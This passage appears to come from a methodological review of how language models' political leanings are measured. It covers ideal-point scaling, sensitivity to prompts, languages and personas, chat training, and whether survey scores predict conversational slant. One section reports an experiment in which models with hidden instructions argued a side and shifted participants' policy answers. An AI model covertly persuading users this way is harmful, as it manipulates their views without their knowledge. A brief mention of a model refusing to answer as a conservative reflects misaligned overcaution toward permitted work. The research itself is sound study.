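A vote can reveal a lot about legislators and still be useless for a language model. In *Building an Archetype*, Chumacero (2026) studied 4,609 roll calls from Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–22. Five language models read each proposal and predicted how eight ideological types, such as a socialist or a conservative, would vote on it. Each model could classify only 2,252 to 2,612 of the proposals. The others were procedural or unclear, and some texts gave only the number of an amendment. A human expert kept only the 1,452 on which left and right would be expected to disagree.

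The convention's members knew what the numbered amendments contained, so their votes on them may have divided sharply between left and right. An item response model would then give these votes a high discrimination. If a researcher applied that discrimination to a language model that was given only the amendment numbers, its guesses would count as strong evidence of ideology.

Clear texts can also mislead if they don't divide left from right. Chumacero measured how often each member voted the way a conservative was predicted to vote. With Grok's predictions, this agreement correlated at −0.59 with how far right the member was on a conventional scale, so left-wing members looked more conservative. When Chumacero kept only proposals where at least two of the eight types were predicted to vote each way, the correlation became +0.87. The negative correlation probably arose because, when every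 type is predicted to vote yes, members agree with the conservative just by voting yes, which left-wing members probably did often in a convention that leaned left.

Procedural votes, such as the points of order in Yuan and colleagues' sample, are less of a problem when researchers scale only legislators. But a motion to adjourn has no political direction for a reader who doesn't know which side wants the delay.

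Naming a bill's sponsor would supply that information, but it would also change what the test measures. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the party and personal details of Swiss legislators, its estimates of their positions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with positions based on votes. A model that can place politicians this accurately could infer from the sponsor which side a bill is on and respond to the party instead of the proposal. Chen and colleagues removed another cue by using only the operative clauses of each motion, because the preambles often contain persuasive language.

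Old bills are also difficult because the law may have changed since the vote. In 2007 Congress voted to raise the federal minimum wage in steps to $7.25 an hour, where it remains. If a model treats that bill as a proposal for today, passing it would change nothing. In the voting formula, the outcome if the bill passes (y) then equals the outcome if it fails (n), so the discrimination is zero, even though the bill had a clear direction for legislators in 2007. The prompt should therefore give the date and describe the law at the time, especially when the bills go back as far as those used by Aldahoul and colleagues, which start in 2007.

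### Building a set of items

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems.

1. Choose the reference group and decide how much of the test each subject should take up before any model answers. Surveys of what voters consider important are one possible guide.
2. Collect many more items than necessary. Take every vote from a set period, and add survey questions on subjects that the parliament avoided.
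3. Remove procedural votes, and any text from which two independent readers can't tell what would change. Add the date and the law then in force, and leave out sponsors' names.
4. Estimate each item's direction, discrimination and cutpoint from people's answers alone. Keep items that separate people well, with cutpoints across the whole range, including the gap between the parties. Make yes the left-wing answer on about half of them.
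5. Include votes held after the models' training data ends, and check whether these votes put the models in the same place as the older ones.
6. Draw many random subsets with the same share of each subject and place the models again with each subset. Then leave out one subject at a time.

The last step shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions. If a model stays to the left of the median voter in nearly every subset, the choice of individual questions probably doesn't explain its position. If it moves to the other side of the median when researchers leave out the questions on gun control, they should report its scores by subject instead of a single position.

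## Stability across prompts, languages and versions

A model's measured position depends on the text around the questions as well as on the questions themselves. Paul Röttger and colleagues made this point about the Political Compass in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to the summary of their finding in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a model's scores can change when researchers paraphrase the prompt slightly or restrict the answers differently. Later studies have measured these effects separately and found that a reworded introduction usually changes very little, but a different language can change the order of the models, and an assigned political role can move a model across half the scale.

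### How chance and prompts share the variation

If a researcher asks a model one question many times under several prompts, the answers can vary for two reasons. The model may answer differently on different runs of the same prompt, and its average answer may differ between prompts. The two parts add up exactly:

Total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance of the averages between prompts

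Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the researcher uses two prompts equally often.

| | Chance of yes, prompt A | Chance of yes, prompt B | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that lowering the temperature in larger open models reduced the variation within each prompt but increased the differences between prompts, so the overall variation stayed roughly constant. The pattern was clearest in the Qwen family. At temperature zero, repeated runs agreed perfectly and all the variation came from the choice of prompt. The near-perfect agreement between repeated runs that Aldahoul and colleagues report at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence of a stable position.

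Researchers can divide the variance between prompts further by varying the language, wording, answer format and role independently. *Navigating the digital spectrum* did this with eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. Each persona had 134,400 possible prompts, too many to run, so the researchers sampled 300 for each combination of model, persona and level of numerical precision. They balanced the sample so that the options for each feature appeared about equally often. For example, each language appeared about 21 times.

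Language was one of the most influential factors, often shifting a score by 0.5–0.8 points on the Political Compass's scale from −10 to 10. The phrasing of the instructions and the labels and order of the options also moved the scores, while numerical precision mattered least. A single pass through the questionnaire uses one combination of these choices, so its result can be badly misleading. In the standard order, a model that always chose the first option would score about 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the authoritarian side of the social axis. Averaging scores from the standard and reversed orders removes this effect.

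A stable score is useful evidence only if the model's answers depend on the content of the statements, because a model that ignores the statements can also have a stable score. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, stayed near the centre whatever the persona, and prompt changes had little effect on it. Only 50% of its most likely answers pointed towards the libertarian left, the share expected by chance, compared with about 70% for Gemma 3 27B.

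### Two audits with opposite results

Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the same statements with ten nearly identical introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "State your opinion on the following proposition:". On the five axes they highlight, which come from three questionnaires, differences between models accounted for 90–98% of the variance and differences between introductions for less than 2%.

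Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, also tested seven models, but placed a description of a political persona before the questions. The 12 personas were economically left or right, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, and ranged from moderate to hardline. Each model responded to 70 statements ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers. The persona accounted for 88–96% of the variance, depending on the axis, and the model for less than 3%.

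Both results can be true of the same models. Suppose two models normally score −4 and −2, so each is one point from their average. Rewording the introduction moves both scores up or down by 0.2, while giving the models a left-wing or right-wing persona moves both scores by 6.

| What the researchers vary | Variance from models | Variance from prompts | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two introductions | 1 | 0.04 | 96% |
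| Two opposed personas | 1 | 36 | 3% |

The models are two points apart in both rows. Only the range of prompts has changed.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is large partly because they wrote the personas to span the political range. They argue that the models' small share does not result from this choice, because a model that refused to play the roles would have raised it. That is true, but the example shows that a wider range of personas also shrinks the models' share, even if the differences between models stay the same.

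The models' share of the variance in the other audit similarly depends on which models are included. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the Compass's economic axis, while the other six scored between −6.3 and −2.5. Based on the published averages, removing Grok would cut the variance between models from about 8.4 to 1.5. The models' share would still be about 96%, so the finding that these introductions hardly matter does not depend on Grok.

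Other changes of wording may still matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average economic score on the Compass was −6.3 across the ten introductions and −5.3 without any of them. That difference is large compared with the standard deviation of the scores under the ten introductions, which was 0.23. The introduction may not be the cause, since the provider could have updated the model between the two tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found a larger effect of phrasing, probably because it compared instructions that differed much more from each other, including role-play wording and demands for an immediate response.

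Effects in points are easier to compare than shares of variance, because they don't depend on what else a study varied.

| Change | Effect on a scale from −10 to 10 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Ten similar introductions | Standard deviation of 0.1–0.4 | Sakhawat and colleagues |
| Repeating the same prompt | Standard deviation of 0–0.9 (economic axis) | Sakhawat and colleagues |
| Another language | Often 0.5–0.8 | *Navigating the digital spectrum* |
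| GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o | 2.2 (economic axis) | Sakhawat and colleagues |
| A political persona | About 5–7 on average | Bućan and colleagues |

The last row is approximate because it converts distances on a map with two 0-to-100 axes and because that study used a different questionnaire. Even so, a persona clearly has a much larger effect than a language, and the effect of similar introductions is hard to distinguish from chance.

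### Languages

A shift of half a point is larger than the distance between many models. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They used the test's official translations, asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated the test four times.

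The five models form ten pairs, and four or five of these changed order between English and Spanish or French, depending on the language and axis. About five would change if the orders in the two languages were unrelated. Some of the pairs were nearly tied in English, so a change in their order means less, but an English ranking of these models is still a poor guide to their ranking in Spanish.

A translated question may be milder or stronger than the original, so the researchers repeated the test with independent translations, paraphrases and a different questionnaire. Differences between languages remained each time, but the size of a particular shift, and sometimes its direction, depended on the version of the test. There is good evidence that language affects these scores, but not that, say, Spanish generally moves a given model to the left.

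Other studies find much smaller effects. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated prompts about rival countries from English into Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting advice tools and found negligible overall differences across five Western European languages. That study kept only the six of 15 models that passed its robustness checks, and models that answer consistently when prompts are reworded may also answer consistently when they are translated.

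The stability of a model's answers may also depend on the subject of the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them international, such as the ownership of Crimea and the dispute over Kashmir. The researchers asked each question directly, added opposing arguments, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question and translated it. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation changed stances more than any other method, and on disputes between countries with different languages the models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. This may be because texts in different languages disagree more about such disputes than about domestic policy. News and commentary in Turkish and Greek, for example, presumably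 disagree far more about the Aegean islands than about whether to raise taxes.

Translating an ideal-point scale raises the problem of measurement invariance again. If every Spanish item is slightly milder than its English original, the votes look the same as if the model had changed position. Swiss referenda could help distinguish a translation effect from a change in position, because the government publishes official texts in several languages and voters in each language region decide on the same proposals.

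### Roles and the person asking

In Bućan and colleagues' audit, right-wing personas moved the models further than left-wing ones. The most extreme economic-right persona moved them 52 points on average on the map with axes from 0 to 100, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Nearly all the models started on the left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target. They ended closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5), so the larger shift is not evidence that they follow right-wing instructions more readily.

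The same explanation probably accounts for only part of another asymmetry. Törnberg and Schimmel, whose prompts stated the asker's politics, found that models moved eight times as far right for a conservative as they did left for a progressive. In the persona study's economic results, the distance available on each side made a difference of only about 1.4 to 1. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80 across only six models. They interpret this as models adjusting to their audience.

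Stronger instructions do not always have stronger effects. On the economic axis, five of the seven models in the persona study gave less left-wing answers as a revolutionary leftist than under a milder left-wing persona. A centrist persona can also change how strongly a model answers more than which side it takes. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option on 21% of economic statements under the centrist persona, down from 61%, while the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. A scale that records only yes or no would not show most of that change.

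### How stable the scaled positions are

Most of these results come from questionnaires with a fixed key. For estimated scales, the main evidence is a test in which Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their survey questions under five alternative prompts. Three of these changed the verb in the instruction to imagine or speak as an American voter, one dropped the role, and one told the model to answer "as an LLM". They compared the answers with those under the original prompt using Cohen's kappa:

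κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa averaged about 0.7 for the reworded instructions and for the prompt without a role, and above 0.6 for "as an LLM". If a model supports half of the proposals under both prompts, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers match. About one in seven answers therefore changed, so Aldahoul and colleagues' description of the positions as essentially invariant to the wording is too strong for individual answers. The averages cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half of the questions under every prompt.

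The effect of the changed answers on the estimated position depends on their direction, which kappa doesn't measure. If a new prompt reverses 15% of a model's answers, it changes about seven answers on the 46-question survey, or 183 on the 1,221 congressional bills.

| | Typical net change if each reversal is equally likely to go left or right | Net change if all go to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 46 survey questions | 6% of answers | 15% of answers |
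| 1,221 bills | 1% of answers | 15% of answers |

As the number of items grows, random reversals increasingly cancel out, but a shift in the same direction on every item does not. With enough items, the standard error becomes tiny while the estimate remains off by the full amount of the shift. Random reversals can still make a model look more moderate than it is. If 80% of a model's answers are liberal, reversing 15% of all its answers at random would leave 71% liberal on average, because more liberal answers than conservative ones would be reversed.

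The overall survey position is therefore probably fairly stable for the 33 models. The scores for individual issues are less stable, and some of them rest on only four questions.

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, estimated ideal points separately for each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B responded to 126 political statements under nine conditions, which combined a persona (liberal, conservative or none) with arguments in the prompt (liberal, conservative or none). Kabir used Clinton and colleagues' item response method, which can leave out refusals instead of scoring them as centrist.

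Telling a model to answer as a conservative moved its estimated position more than giving it conservative arguments did. The estimates varied most under conservative personas or arguments. Both models answered most consistently with a liberal persona, more consistently than with no persona. Kabir concludes that the models represent conservative views less stably. Llama also often refused to answer as a conservative, which may be another reason its estimates varied. Its position under that persona is based on fewer answers, probably on less contentious topics.

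Nine prompts are also too few to show what the scale measures. Kabir's factor analysis of Gemma's answers finds that one dominant dimension explains 58% of the variance and that eight dimensions together explain 100%. The 100% is automatic, because nine sets of answers can differ along at most eight dimensions. The dominant dimension may mainly separate the liberal persona from the conservative one, in which case it might not describe how models differ without an assigned persona.

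Kabir also tested ways of anchoring the scale by comparing legislators' estimated positions with their established scores. Fixing one liberal and one conservative was enough to stabilise the first dimension. The second became stable only when Kabir fixed a third legislator, at the middle of the first dimension and away from the middle of the second. This supports the anchoring method for legislators, but it doesn't test whether the models' positions are meaningful.

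### New versions and chat training

A model's political position can change from one version to the next. Sakhawat and colleagues measured economic scores of −2.8 for GPT-4o, −5.0 for GPT-4.1 and −5.4 for GPT-5, three successive OpenAI models. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact identifier that the software returned with every answer.

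The largest documented change between versions comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Aldahoul and colleagues projected three models onto the voters' scale and found that this training moved all three to the left. They asked each question five times in each of two option orders, and found similar results with the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

| Model | Move to the left, 2022 survey | Move to the left, 2024 survey |
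|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Qwen moved nearly half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican, who are about 7.3 points apart on the 2022 scale. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that chat training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean, and that the text used in earlier training is not the main source.

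The shift is convincing because it appears in all three families and in both surveys, but its cause is less certain. If the base models were partly guessing, chat training could have revealed an existing lean by teaching them to answer. The base models gave mostly the same answers in both option orders, but they could still have tended to answer "Support" regardless of the question.

A habit of this kind may explain why Llama 3 appeared to move towards the authoritarian side after chat training in Sakhawat and colleagues' comparison of base and chat versions. The two base versions scored −0.6 and −0.5 on the Compass's economic axis, and −4.6 and −4.3 on its social axis. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, always answering "strongly disagree" gives about 0 and +4.36. If the scoring is symmetrical, always answering "strongly agree", the first option in Sakhawat and colleagues' prompt,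 gives about 0 and −4.36. Both base models are so close to that point that they may have given the same answer to nearly every statement, in which case the apparent move would have nothing to do with politics.

The comparison would be fairer if the prompt helped the base model recognise the task. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) does this by putting other survey questions and their answers before the test question, which makes the base model's output easier to compare with the chatbot's. The method also automatically generates 50 paraphrases of each question. If base models still scored near the centre under these conditions, the evidence that chat training shifts models' political positions would be much stronger.

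Later training can also change a model's score, and the content of the training text may not explain the direction of the change. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning changed Compass scores significantly, but that politically rich text did not shift them differently from neutral text. A company that adapts a model for customer service should therefore measure the adapted version rather than rely on a published score for the original.

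### Putting the prompts into the estimate

An ideal-point program can include these effects if it treats each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate respondent. GPT-5.4 with a voter prompt in English is then one row of the table, and GPT-5.4 with no role in Spanish is another. The position x of each row has three parts:

x = μ + δ + η

Here μ is the model's average position, δ is the shift the prompt causes in all models, and η is this model's own reaction to this prompt. The vote follows the usual formula, P(yes) = F(βx − α). η is worth including because, in Bućan and colleagues' data, differences in how the models reacted to the same persona accounted for 5–8% of the variance on the two main axes, more than the average differences between models did.

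A hierarchical model estimates all three parts together, along with how widely each varies. When there are few answers for a combination, it pulls the estimate of η towards zero. It also treats 20 rows from one language model as related, not as 20 independent models. Researchers should still estimate α and β from people alone. Otherwise, 40 language models with 25 prompts each would add 1,000 rows to a table with only 16 Supreme Court justices.

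Using several prompts can reduce the error much more than adding items. In the earlier example, five items gave a standard error of 0.55, so 50 items with the same spread would give 0.17 and 500 would give 0.05. But if the model's position also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.40, adding items to a single prompt would not reduce that variation.

| Design | Error from items | Error from prompts | Total error |
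|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, one prompt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 500 items, one prompt | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 500 items, 50 under each of ten prompts | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The last two designs need the same number of answers. Each prompt can have different items and the positions will still be comparable, because the item response model already accounts for the cutpoints.

Averaging over prompts removes only the effects that differ between them. If all ten prompts are in English, ask the model to act as an American voter and force it to choose, the average still contains any shift those features cause. The data also can't identify a position independent of any prompt, because adding one unit to every prompt shift δ and subtracting one from every model position μ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The program therefore has to set the average δ to zero, which makes μ the model's position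 under the average prompt in the set. Researchers should choose that set before they see the results and publish it. For a claim about ordinary users, the set could match the languages and instructions those users actually use.

The result is a distribution of positions for each model. Suppose two models both average −0.5 on a scale where the median voter is at 0. If the first model's standard deviation across prompts is 0.1, it is to the left of the median voter under practically every prompt. If the second model's is 0.8, it is to the right of the median voter under about a quarter of them. Researchers should also report which prompts put the second model to the right, since someone who uses it in Spanish or gives it a role may get those results most of the time.

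## Whether the score predicts ordinary conversations

People ask chatbots to explain a law or help with an essay far more often than they ask how the chatbot would vote on a bill, and they usually don't tell it to pretend to be a voter or a member of Congress. If a scaled position usefully describes a model's politics, it should help predict the slant of its replies to these ordinary requests. The evidence so far suggests that the general leftward lean found in surveys also appears in conversation, but a model's position relative to other models may not stay the same.

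### Replaying real conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that Americans had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put them to five newer models. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with those two models. A language model classified 1,493 of the 42,300 conversations with users in the United States as political, and the researchers kept the 1,019 that had no more than three turns.

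Three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) saw the original reply and the five new ones side by side, in shuffled order and without names. They labelled each reply liberal, neutral or conservative. All three judges gave valid labels for 883 conversations, and a label counted if at least two judges chose it. The net liberal lean is the percentage of liberal replies minus the percentage of conservative ones.

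| Source of the replies | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% | +23.5 |

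All six sets of replies lean liberal on balance, as the models' survey answers do. But the judges rated most replies neutral, and the survey had no neutral option. A forced-choice survey can therefore show which way a model leans but exaggerate how often users would notice the lean.

The labels are also noisy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.38 between pairs of judges. If each judge used the three labels about as often as the table shows, two judges would agree by chance on about 60% of replies, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean they agreed on about 75%.

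Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that all five newer models lean more liberal than the original replies, but the evidence doesn't support this for Grok. Its net lean is less than one point higher than that of the original replies, well within sampling error, and the significant difference they report comes from its smaller share of neutral replies. Grok's average also depends heavily on one unusual subject. The judges labelled 59.4% of its replies to 66 prompts about Nazi alternate histories as conservative, and those replies make up about a third of all its conservative replies. Without those prompts, its net lean would be between +9 and +12.

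The replay is a weak test of whether survey positions predict slant in conversation, because only two of the newer models clearly appear in both sets of results. Claude's average across the eight survey issues was 0.34, close to the median voter, while DeepSeek's was about −0.09, slightly to the left of the average strong Democrat. In conversation, Claude leaned slightly more liberal than DeepSeek, though the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's models were among the most liberal on the survey, yet the original GPT replies had the smallest lean. But those replies came from much older versions, so the comparison may not be fair.

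The mix of subjects could explain some of the mismatch. Claude's most conservative survey answers were about guns and abortion, and those answers would hardly affect the average slant of its conversations if users rarely asked about either subject. A better test would use each model's gun control score to predict the slant of its replies about guns, and do the same for the other issues. Replaying the conversations through all 43 models would provide enough data to estimate a useful correlation.

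### Whether models change people's minds

In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans about four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the software randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. One had no conversation, and in another the participant talked to a model instructed to present both sides. In the other four, the participant talked for three minutes with a model that had scored as conservative or liberal on that issue, and that either behaved naturally or had hidden instructions to argue its side. The participant then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

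The next table gives the odds of a conservative answer compared with the two conditions without advocacy. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Model in the conversation | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored conservative, no instructions to argue | 0.97 | 0.81–1.17 |
| Scored liberal, no instructions to argue | 0.99 | 0.82–1.19 |
| Scored conservative, told to argue that side | 2.16 | 1.74–2.67 |
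| Scored liberal, told to argue that side | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 |

If someone would otherwise have a 50% chance of giving the conservative answer, an odds ratio of 2.16 raises that chance to 68%, and one of 0.65 lowers it to 39%.

The conditions without instructions test the score most directly. On gun control, for example, the conservative models included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with a survey score of 1.05, and the liberal ones included GPT-4o, with −0.02. The average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat differ by about as much. Overall, though, the experiment detected no difference between how the conservative and liberal models affected people's answers. It could still have missed a small effect. The upper end of the interval is equivalent to a shift of roughly 1.4 percentage points on the researchers' scale, and they cite an average effect of 0.8 points on vote choice for advertisements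 in the 2020 presidential race.

Either the models gave similar replies despite their different survey scores, or their replies differed but three minutes of conversation changed few minds. Independent readers could label the transcripts to find out which. Aldahoul and colleagues report that 50% of the conversations without instructions ended on the side the model's score implied, compared with 60% of those with instructions. If these figures describe the models' own statements, the score predicted the model's side no better than chance in conversations without instructions, but if they describe the participants' final answers, they only repeat the main result.

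The conditions with instructions show that a company or anyone else who controls a chatbot's hidden instructions can use it to persuade people. They show little about the score, because the researchers told each model to argue only for the side it had already scored on. Giving the same instructions to models from both ends of the scale would show whether the starting position matters. Aldahoul and colleagues also report an average shift of 3.5 points towards the model's measured position. That average combines almost no shift without instructions and a shift of about 10 points with them, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of an ordinary conversation.

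### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Outside politics, models' questionnaire answers often predict their behaviour badly. Contreras asked 25 models about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing ambiguous requests, then had 151 people rate the models' replies to everyday prompts. The correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. For caution, which people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by judge models, so unreliable ratings don't explain the low average.

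These questions were about the models' own habits, and a policy question may be closer to the behaviour it is meant to predict. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested values and personality without asking models to describe their replies. They gave eight open models established questionnaires, then measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real people's requests. Earlier research had linked these replies to the same values and traits.

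The two methods' rankings of values and traits correlated at only 0.11–0.31 on average, compared with 0.74–0.77 for long and short questionnaires on the same subject. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of the replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular demographic groups. This changed their questionnaire answers in realistic ways, but without matching changes in the probabilities of the replies. A model told to answer as a voter might likewise change its survey answers but not its responses to ordinary questions.

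In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct political test. They collected 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models for their stance in several formats. They compared the formats on 2,000 of the posts, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. On 1,460 of these, the model gave the same answer to at least four of five multiple-choice questions, but its free reply to the politician matched that answer only 59.8% of the time.

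Many mismatches were probably milder than a switch from support to opposition, because the labels also included "neutral" and "not sure". The researchers examined 30 posts on which the formats disagreed, with three labels for each post. They found three labelling mistakes and 22 cases in which the model expressed its stance weakly or with qualifications. Multiple choice can therefore make a weak leaning look like a firm position. Gemma 3 12B is also a fairly small model, and larger ones may be more consistent.

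Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined questionnaires with free text instead of choosing between them. The study gave 20 chatbots four scores:

- how closely their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- whether their policy recommendations were left-wing, centrist or right-wing
- how positively they wrote about 290 public figures on the left and right
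- their average result on three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass

Rozado converted the scores from four methods to standard deviations from the mean and averaged them. All four methods showed a general leftward lean. In the combined ranking, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had the strongest lean, and a small Gemma model and an early Grok had the weakest. These chatbots are now out of date, but the methods' agreement on direction is evidence that the questionnaire format alone did not create the lean.

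The combined score is less useful for deciding whether a questionnaire predicts free text, because averaging hides disagreement between the measures. A chatbot that is one standard deviation left of the mean on the questionnaires and one right of it on wording gets the same average as a chatbot at the mean on both. The correlations between the four scores would be more informative. Standardising also puts the average chatbot at zero, so the combined score ranks chatbots without showing how far their positions are from people's.

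### Estimating ideal points from text

Researchers can also estimate positions from the text itself. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, replaced votes with word counts. Their method finds the topics in a set of texts and estimates how the wording on each topic changes with the author's position. For a text about a single topic, the formula is:

Expected uses of a word = θβ × e^(xη)

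Here θ is how much the text discusses the topic, β is how common the word is in neutral writing on it, x is the author's ideal point, and η is the word's political slant. For a text on several topics, the program adds up the results.

Suppose η is −0.7 for the phrase "background checks", and a neutral senator would use the phrase twice in a speech about guns. A senator at −1 would use it about four times on average, and one at +1 about once. The slant η works much like an item's discrimination in the voting formula, and the program estimates it without knowing anyone's party.

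Positions estimated from US senators' speeches correlated at 0.88 with positions based on their votes, and those estimated from tweets correlated at 0.94. The method can also avoid errors caused by protest votes. Bernie Sanders was only the 17th most liberal senator by votes, partly because he opposed a surveillance reform for not going far enough, but he was the most liberal by speeches.

The method's weakness is that it counts words without regard to what the author says about them. Jeff Sessions, a conservative, looked moderate partly because he criticised DACA, a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. Liberal senators used the term much more often, so mentioning DACA moved his estimate to the left.

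This would be a serious problem for chatbots, which often repeat the words in a user's question and describe positions they don't endorse. A reply that sets out both sides would use both parties' vocabulary and score near the centre. A one-sided reply that repeatedly quotes the opposing side might also score there. Researchers could estimate each word's slant from senators' texts alone and then place the chatbots on that scale. But senators write speeches to win support, and a word that indicates a senator's politics may not indicate any political leaning when a chatbot uses it to explain a law.

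### Turning comparisons into a scale

A reader can take the meaning of a reply into account, and it is often easier to decide which of two replies is more liberal than to give each a score. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into positions:

P(A is judged more liberal than B) = e^a/(e^a + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the positions of A and B, and higher numbers are more liberal. This is the same logistic curve as in the voting formula, except that it compares one respondent's position with another's instead of with an item's cutpoint.

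Suppose readers choose model A over model B 70% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. The distance from A to B is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the distance from B to C is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so A is about 1.25 units from C. Readers should therefore choose A over C about 78% of the time. If they choose A only half the time, the replies probably differ in more ways than one scale can represent.

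In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT choose the more liberal or more conservative senator in each of 5,151 pairs of US senators, given only their names, parties and states. The scale built from its choices correlated at 0.967 with NOMINATE scores. Much of this correlation comes from separating the parties, since it was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The scale also put Sanders at the liberal end, as did surveyed political activists.

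Aldahoul and colleagues already have the data to do this for chatbots, because their judges also ranked the six replies to each question from most conservative to most liberal. Each ranking contains 15 pairs, so the judges' rankings across the 883 conversations provide nearly 40,000 comparisons, although those from the same ranking aren't independent. Like a scale built from models' votes alone, this one would show only how the six sources compare with one another. Researchers could anchor it to people by having Democrats and Republicans answer some of the same questions and including their replies in the rankings.

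### When models judge models

Using language models as judges makes some of this evidence circular. If the judges share the lean being measured, they may label a mildly liberal reply as neutral and a truly neutral one as conservative. The zero point would then be wrong and every model's net liberal lean would be too low, though the order of the models might still be correct. The judges also see six replies at once, so the least liberal reply in a liberal set may look conservative by comparison.

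OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each made both judges and judged models, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe their judges as coming from companies that made none of the judged models. There is no obvious sign that judges favoured their own company's models, since Mistral Large 3 got the most liberal result. The researchers could check this by leaving out judges made by the same company as the model being judged. Rozado's study has a similar weakness, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled both the policy recommendations and the tone towards public figures, and the tested models included some from OpenAI.

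Comparing judge models with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Contreras found a possible example in a trait that covers how readily a model adapts to and engages with the user. The models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons, so it may be chance.

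Wu and colleagues could compare ChatGPT's judgements with senators' votes, but there is no such record for chatbots' replies. The best substitute is to have people from both parties rate a sample of the replies and check whether the judge models' ratings match theirs.

### What activation probes measure

Another line of research looks inside the model. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein asked open models to write from the perspective of particular American legislators. While the models processed these prompts, the researchers recorded their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it handles text. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a legislator's NOMINATE score from those numbers:

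Predicted score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here each h is an activation, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit the legislators' known scores. The probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, and changing the relevant activations made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

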